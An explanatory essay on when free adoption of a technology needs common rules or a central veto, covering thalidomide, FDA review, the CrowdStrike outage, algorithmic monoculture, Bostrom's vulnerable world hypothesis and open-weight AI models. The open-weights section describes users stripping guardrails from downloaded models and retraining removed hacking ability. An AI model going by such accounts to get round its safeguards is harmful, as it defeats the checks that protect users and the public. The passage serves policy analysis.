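Not all of these deaths result from mistaken choices, because some resistance would develop even if doctors prescribed antibiotics only to people who needed them. Antibiotics also save far more lives than resistance takes, and many people in poor countries still die because they cannot get them. Deaths from resistance among children under five fell by more than half between 1990 and 2021. The review credits this largely to vaccination, infection control and better access to care. A rule that simply made antibiotics scarcer could therefore do more harm than good.

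More selective rules have had some success. In 1995, Denmark banned avoparcin, an antibiotic that farmers used to make animals grow faster. Over the next five years, resistance to the drug in one common gut bacterium from Danish chickens fell from about 73% to 6%. Information alone seems to do less. In an English trial published in 2016, letters telling family doctors that they prescribed more antibiotics than most nearby practices reduced their prescriptions by about 3%.

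### Thalidomide

Medicines allow a more direct comparison, because in the late 1950s some countries let doctors and patients decide on a drug that others kept off the market. In October 1957, the West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as an over-the-counter sedative and promoted it as exceptionally safe. Many pregnant women took it for sleeplessness or nausea. It severely damaged embryos in early pregnancy, and many babies were born with shortened or missing limbs.

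| Country | Status of thalidomide | Affected births (approximate) | Per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | On sale from 1957 | 5,000 | 90 |
| United Kingdom | On sale from 1958 | 2,000 | 40 |
| United States | Never approved at the time | 17 | 0.1 |

Perhaps 10,000 babies were affected worldwide, and many died soon after birth. East Germany also refused to license the drug and had few cases, if any, although it bordered West Germany, which had the most.

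An American company applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. Under the law then, approval was automatic after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer in charge, thought the safety data were poor and kept sending the application back as incomplete. In early 1961 she read a British doctor's report of nerve damage in patients and began asking whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. Doctors in West Germany and Australia identified the birth defects later that year, and Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide in November.

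Kelsey's veto prevented great suffering, though the table somewhat overstates how much. At West Germany's rate, the United States would have had about 16,000 affected births, but that rate reflects four years of sales, and American sales would have lasted only about one. The drug still reached some Americans, because the company had given about 2.5 million tablets to more than a thousand doctors as part of a supposed trial. These tablets caused some of the 17 American cases. Advocates for survivors believe the true number of American cases is higher.

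Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she first objected. Her delay gave evidence time to appear from patients in countries that had allowed the drug. The United States therefore benefited from being a late adopter, as the later regions do in the model of staged adoption. If every country had waited, somebody would have had to find the danger in trials, and few companies then tested drugs on pregnant animals.

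### The cost of delayed medicines

In 1962 Congress responded to thalidomide by ending automatic approval and requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the first influential attempt to measure the law's cost. He found that the number of genuinely new drugs fell from more than 40 a year in the decade before the law to about 16 a year afterwards, while the proportion that were useless hardly changed. He estimated that patients' net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their prescription drugs.

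Peltzman judged usefulness mainly by demand, assuming that doctors would learn from experience and stop prescribing drugs that didn't work. Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins questioned this method in 1975, and an official review of older drugs has since given their doubts much support. By 1984 the FDA had dealt with 3,443 products marketed before the law and found 1,051 of them ineffective, including many that doctors had been prescribing for years.

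Critics also pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and fell in other countries too. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had tightened its rules less. They found that new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a third of their earlier level in Britain and a sixth in the United States. Peltzman was probably right that the law blocked or delayed useful drugs, but he seems to have blamed it for too much of the decline and underestimated the value of removing useless drugs.

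Two heart drugs show that both delaying a drug and allowing it can do harm. British doctors could prescribe propranolol from 1965, but the FDA did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1976. Some Americans probably died of strokes and heart attacks that the drug would have prevented. However, in 1970 British doctors also began using practolol, a similar drug that the FDA never approved. Its maker withdrew it from general use five years later because it had damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings.

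A later change in the FDA's speed provides better evidence. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that allowed the agency to hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and three colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from faster access and lost at most 56,000 to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. The same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, so speed probably did some harm. The FDA had apparently been too slow, which supports paying for faster review but does not show that patients would have been better off without review.

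### Does later technology repair the damage?

Defenders of free adoption often reply that new technology eventually solves the problems of old technology. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, partly agrees. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay on his website, he writes that one version of a civilisation's technology often causes a problem and the next version fixes it, but that this "does not happen automatically, and requires intentional human effort". He cites the recovery of the ozone layer as one example.

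The history supports his view that effort is needed. DuPont stopped looking for substitutes when regulation seemed unlikely and started again when it seemed likely. New antibiotics have been slow to appear partly because doctors would keep a good one in reserve, so its maker would sell very little. England now pays a fixed annual fee for some antibiotics, however much doctors use, to make developing them worthwhile. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, adds that much progress comes from better norms and organisations, not from technology. Leaded petrol is an example, since engineers knew of an alternative from the beginning.

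The argument fails, however, if people cannot recover from the first error. Every success on Buterin's list was a response to damage that people had lived with for years. A disaster that killed everyone, or destroyed the institutions needed for a repair, would leave no chance to correct the error. Luck also helped in the ozone case. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen noted that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. He thought that if industry had used bromine compounds instead of chlorine compounds, there could have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in every season, by the 1970s, before scientists knew what to look for.

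Buterin accepts much of this. His essay makes an exception for AI because it could cause human extinction, and he wants people to speed up defensive technologies rather than technology in general. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how many technologies should be exceptions and whether anyone can identify them in time.

### When free adoption needs a common rule

People who freely adopt a technology usually correct harmful errors if they suffer the harm themselves, notice it soon, can tell what caused it, and can stop without losing out to others. The British family doctors who bought their own computers were in roughly this position.

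Testing and honest labels may be enough when adopters can see the harm but cannot judge a product before using it. But if the harm is severe and permanent, as with thalidomide, somebody needs the power to withhold the product until the tests are done. When the harm falls mostly on outsiders, information alone will not stop it, because the people who receive the information aren't the ones who suffer. A binding rule is even more important when companies compete, because it lets a company that wants to stop do so without being undercut.

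None of the successful rules here required a central authority to choose one technology for everybody. Governments banned lead in petrol, and refiners found other ways to raise octane. It was harder to discover that a rule was needed, which took population-wide blood tests in the case of lead and atmospheric chemistry in the case of CFCs. No individual adopter would have paid for this research, so even a society that leaves most choices about technology to its members needs an independent body to look for harm they cannot see.

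## Can free adoption still create a single point of failure?

Adopters can also create a single point of failure by all choosing the same product. Each hospital or airline may have good reasons to pick the best one on the market, but together they can end up with a monoculture, in which many users rely on one system or on near-identical ones. Even though the decision to adopt was distributed, one fault can then cause a correlated failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a cause. Buyers have little reason to prevent this, because one more customer hardly changes the risk, and most of the added risk falls on other people.

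### One faulty file

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. Nobody has to buy it, but by April 2024 it protected 298 of the 500 largest American companies and 43 of the 50 states, according to testimony in *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the record of a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing.

These customers had chosen Falcon, but CrowdStrike controlled some of its updates centrally. New versions of the program went out in stages, and a customer could stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also sent small files describing new methods of attack, ten to twelve times a day. Because it treated these files as data rather than code, it sent them to all customers "in one session", and customers could not delay them.

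In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a feature to its Falcon software for detecting attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed for almost five months because the tests and the first few files accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never had to look for a value there. On 19 July a new file required a specific value in that field. An automatic checker approved the file because it wrongly assumed that Falcon would supply all 21 values. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read the missing value. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error crashes the whole computer.

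CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations, some emergency call systems failed, and banks had trouble processing transactions. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the losses at $5.4 billion.

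Failures in a small share of computers did so much damage because many of those computers belonged to organisations that run critical services. Market share is therefore a poor guide to this kind of risk. CrowdStrike led its market with only 17.7% of sales, so a regulator looking for monopolies might not have been concerned.

### Slow repair and staged release

Withdrawing the file did not fix the computers that had already crashed. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, often before they could download the corrected file, so somebody had to delete the faulty file from each machine by hand. Repairing a failure caused by one company therefore depended on thousands of separate IT departments. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) warns that computers with encrypted disks might also need a recovery key. A congressman from Mississippi told the hearing that rural areas could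 have waited days for a qualified person. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and about 99% of the usual number of computers were back online by 29 July.

A staged release would probably have prevented almost all of this, because the fault appeared soon after a computer loaded the file. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. If it had started with its own computers, perhaps no customer would have noticed the fault. CrowdStrike now sends files to its own computers first, then to customers who volunteer to go early, and then to the rest, who can wait longer or refuse the files altogether. Another security company, Symantec, had already begun releasing its updates gradually after a similar accident in 2007.

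Better checking alone would probably not have been enough. CrowdStrike was sending out ten to twelve files a day, or about 4,000 a year. Even if only one in 40,000 were faulty, a bad file would reach every customer about once a decade.

Staging has a drawback for security software. Adam Meyers, the executive who testified for CrowdStrike, warned that customers who wait will lack the latest information about threats. A week's delay could leave them open to a new attack, but an hour's delay is worth accepting to avoid an outage on this scale.

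### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that a monoculture can do harm even without a fault like the one that set off the CrowdStrike outage. In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the recruiters make their mistakes independently. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

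Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 2 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. The algorithm ranks them correctly 70% of the time, and a recruiter 50%. A mistake always puts the best candidate last and leaves the other two in the right order. The table shows a firm's average gain under these made-up numbers.

| | Other firm uses the algorithm | Other firm uses its recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 4.50 | 6.05 |
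| Firm uses its recruiter | 4.45 | 4.75 |

Each firm gains more by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it and get 4.50 each, although they would have got 4.75 each if both had kept their recruiters. With the shared algorithm, both firms overlook the best candidate 30% of the time. Two independent recruiters both overlook her only 25% of the time, because each gives her a separate chance. The pair does best when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its recruiter, since they then both overlook her only 15% of the time. But the firm with the recruiter would gain slightly by switching to the algorithm.

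Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey slower. They prove that, for one standard model of imperfect rankings, there is always some level of accuracy at which a shared algorithm has this effect. The effect can disappear if the algorithm is accurate enough. In the example, the firms would be better off sharing an algorithm that was right more than 75% of the time. In another standard model, sharing makes no difference. The losses in their numerical examples are small, about 4% in one and less than 0.2% in another.

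*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) sets a limit on the loss for any number of firms and sources of advice. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) Firms that choose selfishly achieve, on average, at least half of the best possible total if no candidate has negative value and, roughly, if each source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one.

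Kleinberg and colleagues call this result reassuring, and it rules out the worst outcomes feared for ordinary hiring. However, losing half is still a large loss, and the guarantee weakens if the advice is systematically biased. The guarantee also covers only averages, so every firm could still fail together in an occasional year.

### People whom every system rejects

An average also doesn't show who bears the loss. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, one qualified applicant in 100,000 will be rejected by all five. If they use the same software, one in ten will be. The number of wrong rejections is the same either way, but with shared software they all fall on the same people, who have nowhere else to apply.

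*Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, calls this outcome homogenisation. Their measure compares how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen if the failures were independent. In the example above, the first rate is 10,000 times the second. In their experiments, training systems on the same data reliably made outcomes more alike, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for demographic groups. Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed results that depended heavily on how developers had adapted it.

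A 2023 study by Connor Toups, Bommasani and others found the same problem in commercial systems for recognising text, images and speech. For some people, every system on the market gave wrong results. When one system improved, it mostly helped people whom a rival system already served correctly.

Buying from different suppliers may help less than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines more than 350 language models, using their answers on two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard's multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. It was also higher between more accurate models,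 even when they came from different developers.

The study acknowledges that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so accurate models may tend to give the same ones. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models share. This makes little difference to someone who uses one model to check another, because the checking model will miss the shared mistake either way.

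More accurate models can still be safer when their errors are correlated. If two models are each wrong on 30% of questions, independently, both will be wrong on 9%. If two better models are each wrong on 5% of questions, and always the same ones, both will be wrong on only 5%, even though the second model adds no protection.

### Many AI agents under one owner

A single owner could in principle avoid a monoculture by deliberately choosing a variety of systems. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that even when an organisation controls all of the AI agents it uses, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

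One danger is a cascade, in which a mistake grows as it passes from agent to agent. In one invented example, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. A second agent orders materials for the larger number, a third reorganises the factory, and a fourth books trucks and warehouses. Each treats the previous agent's output as fact. Another danger is monoculture. In a second invented example, five fraud-detection agents built on one model all miss the same new type of fraud, and their agreement makes the result look trustworthy.

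Reid and colleagues say that organisations usually build all their agents on the same model, because using several costs more and is less convenient. Their examples show how these failures could happen, not how often they do, but they make it hard to argue that common ownership is enough to prevent them. An owner is better placed than a market to fix the problem, since it can order one agent to check another's figures or use a different model for the checker, but it must first decide that the protection is worth paying for.

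### Perrow and high-reliability organisations

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow explained why some systems are hard to control under any arrangement, focusing on two properties, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not expect and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, with little time to pause and few substitutes when a part fails.

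His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

Perrow argued that complex systems need local control, because the people closest to a fault must work out what is happening and improvise. He thought tightly coupled systems need central control, because staff must carry out prescribed steps with no time for discussion. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs both kinds of control, which he believed no organisation could fully provide together. He concluded that serious accidents in such systems were inevitable, even if rare, and that society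 should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons. He also warned that safety devices can cause accidents by making a system more complicated.

The CrowdStrike outage partly fits this account. A safety product caused the failure, which spread too quickly for customers to intervene. However, the fault was simple, and one more test would have caught it. Staged release loosens the coupling by giving people time to notice a problem.

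Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more hopeful. From the 1980s they studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, which run dangerous technology with very few accidents. They found that a carrier's crew could combine the two kinds of control that Perrow thought incompatible. A strict hierarchy handled routine work, but when aircraft were landing in quick succession, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop the landings. On one carrier, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. Commanders diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and publicly commended the seaman the next day. The Post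 Office, by contrast, prosecuted people whose accounts revealed faults in Horizon.

The Berkeley group chose organisations that had succeeded, so it could not show that their habits were the reason. James C. Scott's study of failed government schemes has the opposite weakness. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the Berkeley group's theory and Perrow's against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a troubling number of near misses and sided mostly with Perrow.

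The carriers are still good evidence that one organisation can combine central rules with a local power to stop. This would be harder in a market, because a carrier's crew trains together constantly, whereas CrowdStrike's customers were thousands of separate organisations, and none of them could stop the file from reaching the others.

### When a shared system is worth the risk

Defenders of standardisation point out that a shared system can be better tested, because many users split the cost, and that its supplier can repair it everywhere at once. CrowdStrike told Congress that its customers have "community immunity", because an attack on one helps it protect the rest. The claim is plausible, though the company has an interest in making it. The channel that delivered the faulty file normally delivers protection, and it also delivered the correction to every computer still running.

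Sharing a component can be worse when there is no shared way to repair it. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that developers had built into a vast number of programs. Nobody could repair all the copies centrally, and many organisations did not know they had one. An American government review board predicted in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer.

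A shared flaw does not always cause simultaneous failures. Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft all had the same flawed flight-control software, which caused two crashes more than four months apart, killing 346 people. After the second crash, in March 2019, regulators grounded the whole fleet, and Boeing changed the software on every aircraft. The shared design made the flaw easier to fix everywhere, but regulators had missed the chance to ground the fleet after the first crash.

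Whether better testing outweighs correlated failure depends on how damage grows with the number of simultaneous failures. Suppose 100 hospitals can either run separate systems, each with a 5% chance of failing in a given year, or share a better one with a 1% chance of failing at all 100 hospitals at once. On average, five hospitals a year fail with separate systems and one with the shared system. If every hospital failure does the same damage, sharing reduces the average damage to a fifth.

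But if damage rises with the square of the number that fail, as in the earlier example of twenty regions, expected damage is about 30 with separate systems and 100 with the shared one. The shared system would have to fail less than 0.3% of the time to come out ahead. (This counts all failures in the same year as simultaneous, which is unfair to the separate systems.)

If the supplier releases each update in stages and stops when a fault has caused ten hospitals to fail, the expected damage from the shared system falls from 100 to 1. Standardisation is then much safer, and gradual release matters more than variety. Staged release works only for faults that arrive with an update and appear quickly. It would not help if the hospitals shared a data centre that lost power, or if an attacker found a weakness already present in all of them. Attackers also have more reason to look for weaknesses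 in a system that everyone uses.

Variety is most valuable where staging cannot help and a simultaneous failure would do great harm. It also has to be in the right place. If a hospital's main system and its backup run the same security software, a rival product at a hospital in the next town gives it little protection. Buying a second system for the most critical work, or having staff practice working on paper, would protect it more. Few buyers will pay for this to protect other people, so governments may have to require it for essential services or pay for it themselves.

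## When is it safer for one authority to control access?

A central veto is most useful when one mistake could harm everyone and nobody could undo it. Few medicines or computer programs meet both conditions. Some biological research does, and people disagree about whether the most capable AI models do. The strongest argument for a veto starts with a hypothetical technology that fully meets both.

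### The urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls by luck rather than care, and that people cannot uninvent a technology.

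His main example is "easy nukes", a scenario in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In the imagined scenario, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If a government had banned nuclear physics, people would have wondered why, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway.

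Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they could, whatever the punishment. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual". One in a million is 8,000 people worldwide, and the harm they can do depends on how many of them have the means. Suppose 80,000 people have the skill and equipment to make a weapon that could destroy a city, and they are no more malicious than anyone else. The chance that at least one of them belongs to the residual is about 8%. If a new tool gives the same ability to 8 million people, about eight of them will belong to the residual, and an attack is nearly certain. An authority that withheld the tool could prevent this without knowing who the eight were.

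The hypothesis itself is more general. It holds that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law
- the world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems
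- people and governments have a wide range of motives, including selfish and, rarely, apocalyptic ones

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop of more than 50% in global economic output lasting over a decade.

Weapons that are easy to make are only one way this could happen. A new weapon could also give an advantage to whichever state strikes first, or millions of people could each do a little damage for their own benefit, as they did with leaded petrol, but with far worse results. Bostrom also considers a technology whose danger is hidden, so people would use it even if they coordinated perfectly. A central authority would protect against that danger only if it judged the technology better than everyone else did.

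### What control would require

Bostrom considers several milder remedies and finds them too weak to rely on. One is to reduce the number of people who want to cause mass destruction. He estimates that halving that number would cut the risk from easy weapons by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. If it could take anywhere from one to a million, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely, halving the number of attackers would help only if the number needed fell between the new total and the old one. That range is less than a third of one step, or about a twentieth of the whole.

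He concludes that only two changes would give general protection. One is policing that can stop almost any individual before they act. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to computers. If software detects suspicious behaviour, an officer watches the recording and can send the police or a drone. At about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's output. The other is global governance strong enough to make states comply, which a single dominant superpower could also provide.

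Bostrom's argument begins as a case for withholding a dangerous technology. But the ingredients of his imaginary bomb are everywhere, so nobody could withhold them, and the argument ends with requiring everyone in the world to wear a freedom tag. That is a mandate, so the objections to mandates apply in full. An ordinary veto is enough where a technology depends on something scarce, such as enriched uranium. Bostrom himself suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anybody buy a machine to make it.

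*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay responding to Bostrom, describes him as arguing for greater state capacity. Bostrom says his hypothesis is a reason to build such capacity, but he doesn't say whether that reason outweighs the reasons against.

### Doubts about the hypothesis and the controller

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. History is some evidence against it, because no invention has yet caused a disaster that killed 15% of humanity. Such a disaster would leave plenty of witnesses, so the common reply that nobody would be alive to record a failure applies only to extinction. However, past inventions are weak evidence about abilities that nobody has had before. Evidence from elsewhere in the universe is no better. Nielsen (2023) opens his notes on the hypothesis with a passage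 by the astronomer Carl Sagan, who considered the idea that technological civilisations always destroy themselves and called such despair premature.

The urn may also be misleading, because it suggests that an invention's colour is fixed in advance. A pathogen is less dangerous when people have vaccines, clean air and a way to detect outbreaks. The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that nobody can take precautions against a danger they have not foreseen, so a society's best protection is to gain knowledge and wealth fast enough to solve problems as they appear. Bostrom partly allows for this, since he says that protective technology can close vulnerabilities. The two disagree mainly about whether protection will arrive in time, which probably depends on the technology.

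A controller would also make mistakes. Suppose a surveillance system catches 99.9% of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Among 8 billion people, it would flag nearly all of the 8,000 plotters and about 8 million innocent people, about a thousand for every plotter. Bostrom suggests that, after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Even this accurate system would flag ten times that many. Intensive surveillance might also radicalise some people who would otherwise have been harmless.

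A government that vetoes private access to a technology can still misjudge the technology itself. In 1954, American scientists calculated that a secret nuclear test, Castle Bravo, would release the energy of 6 million tonnes of TNT, and 8 million at most. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

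Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots and that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured it, the regime might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way. That would be another irreversible disaster of the kind the system was supposed to prevent. He nevertheless argues that governments might need to build these systems early, because a vulnerability could leave only days to respond. Governments would then be designing the systems before they knew which danger they were for, and as Collingridge warned, the systems would be hard to change later.

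The hypothesis is a good argument for vetoes over a few scarce and dangerous things, but a much weaker one for watching everybody, which would be safe only if the watcher hardly ever made a serious mistake and could never be captured.

### Horsepox

In July 2017 the journal *Science* reported that a Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans had built the horsepox virus from DNA that a company had made to order. Horsepox is not known to be dangerous to people, and the team hoped the work would lead to a safer smallpox vaccine. But horsepox is closely related to smallpox, and the experiment suggested that a skilled laboratory could recreate smallpox too.

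After smallpox was eradicated, the WHO gathered the remaining official stocks of the virus in two laboratories, one American and one Russian. One team later made this central control of access less valuable to every country by showing that someone might be able to obtain the virus without those stocks. No international body had the power to weigh the risk to other countries before the team began its work.

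Publication also required only one acceptance, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. Two journals rejected the team's paper, but *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018 after its committee judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. Evans's defenders pointed out that scientists had built the polio virus in 2002, so experts already expected that someone could build a larger one. Evans also argued that the authorities needed to accept that this was possible. Critics replied that he had removed any doubt that it could be done and had made the task easier for others.

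Nobody is known to have misused the work, but we can learn little from that because the risk was always small in any given year. The team needed DNA from a supplier, and a supplier can refuse an order, so a veto at that point could have worked with little intrusion. In 2017, however, suppliers checked orders for dangerous sequences voluntarily, so a customer could look for one that didn't.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

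The best time to veto an AI model is before its developer publishes the weights. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5, and later add a classifier for every user at once, because the model ran only on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. A developer that has published the weights can do neither. It can post a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one will keep it.

People who download a model can also remove its safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps* reports that versions of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with the guardrails removed are available on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They can produce harmful material, although security researchers also use such versions to study weaknesses in software. Cloud companies could refuse to run them, but that is a much weaker check than never releasing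 the model.

A developer can instead try to keep a dangerous ability out of the model. The Beijing company Moonshot AI says it removed hacking-related material from the training of its K3.1 Pro model. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the changes. Nobody had independently verified the result, and the new model still did better than its predecessor. The approach is promising because a user can delete an instruction to refuse more easily than they can restore knowledge the model never had. But judging by these scores, the model kept most of its hacking ability, and someone with enough data and computing power could train the rest back in.

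### What does a release add?

The horsepox team's defenders were making an argument about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A model that gives dangerous instructions adds little risk if anyone can find the same instructions in a library. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess marginal risk for open models. The assessor describes a particular threat, estimates the risk without open models, considers existing defences, and only then asks how much risk open models add. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps.

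Marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available, is the right measure for a decision about one model, but the baseline can rise with each release. Suppose each of ten releases makes a certain attack 5% more likely to succeed than the one before. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but together the ten releases raise the chance of success by 63%. A regulator that judges releases one by one should therefore also compare the risk after each release with the risk at a fixed earlier date.

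The answer also depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. An open model adds less risk if a closed model with the same ability is already on sale and has safeguards that are easy to bypass. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, the research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average.

An average score can hide large differences between a model's abilities. Moonshot published the weights of an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), K3 scored close to leading Western models such as Fable 5 on popular benchmarks, but an independent test by a British institute found it far behind them at hacking. It was also much weaker at mathematics. The hacking test is more relevant than the overall score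 to a decision about cyberattacks.

The Decoder suggests that both gaps could be signs of distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a more capable one. If so, a company that restricts access to a model's most dangerous abilities also leaves rivals fewer examples to copy, which might keep open models behind for longer in those areas. This is speculative, since Moonshot could have neglected hacking and mathematics for other reasons.

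### A laboratory trial with novices

The best direct evidence on marginal risk in biology concerns closed models, but it is relevant to open models that later match them. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave them access to either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, they attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled those needed to reconstruct a virus. The results were published in February 2026.

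| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first row represents about four people in one group and five in the other, so AI did not measurably help novices finish the whole sequence. Novices did somewhat better with AI on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered novices slightly or helped them a lot.

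The trial is good evidence against the claim that the models of mid-2025 let any beginner do advanced virology. Written tests of the models had suggested more danger, probably because they don't require the manual skill and patience that laboratory work does. But the trial has limits that matter for policy. Nobody has published a similar trial with 2026 models. The trial tested novices over eight weeks, whereas a trained biologist might benefit more from the models, and a group of attackers might work for longer. So few participants finished the sequence that the trial could have missed even a doubling of the success rate.

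A result like this supports waiting for better evidence before an irreversible decision only if waiting does little harm. An authority that delays a model by three months to run a new trial deprives people of three months' use. An authority that refuses every model until somebody proves it harmless would block almost all of them, because a trial can rarely rule out a small harmful effect.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

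Moonshot unveiled its AI model K3 on 17 July 2026 and promised to release the weights within ten days. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that demand was so high that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days later. Publishing the weights made commercial sense because other companies could then run the model on their own computers. The prospect of a cheap Chinese model nearly as capable as the best American ones alarmed officials in Washington, some of whom considered restricting such models.

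On 24 July a group of technology companies published a letter against such restrictions. It had 25 signers at first, not including OpenAI, Google or Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Three days later, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (Axios, 2026) listed Google and OpenAI among the signers and called Anthropic the most prominent holdout. By 2 August the letter had 235 signers (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

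The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) argues that open models spread the benefits of AI, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It warns that a few closed models would create "a small number of single points of failure". The signers concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many independent researchers can find and fix weaknesses.

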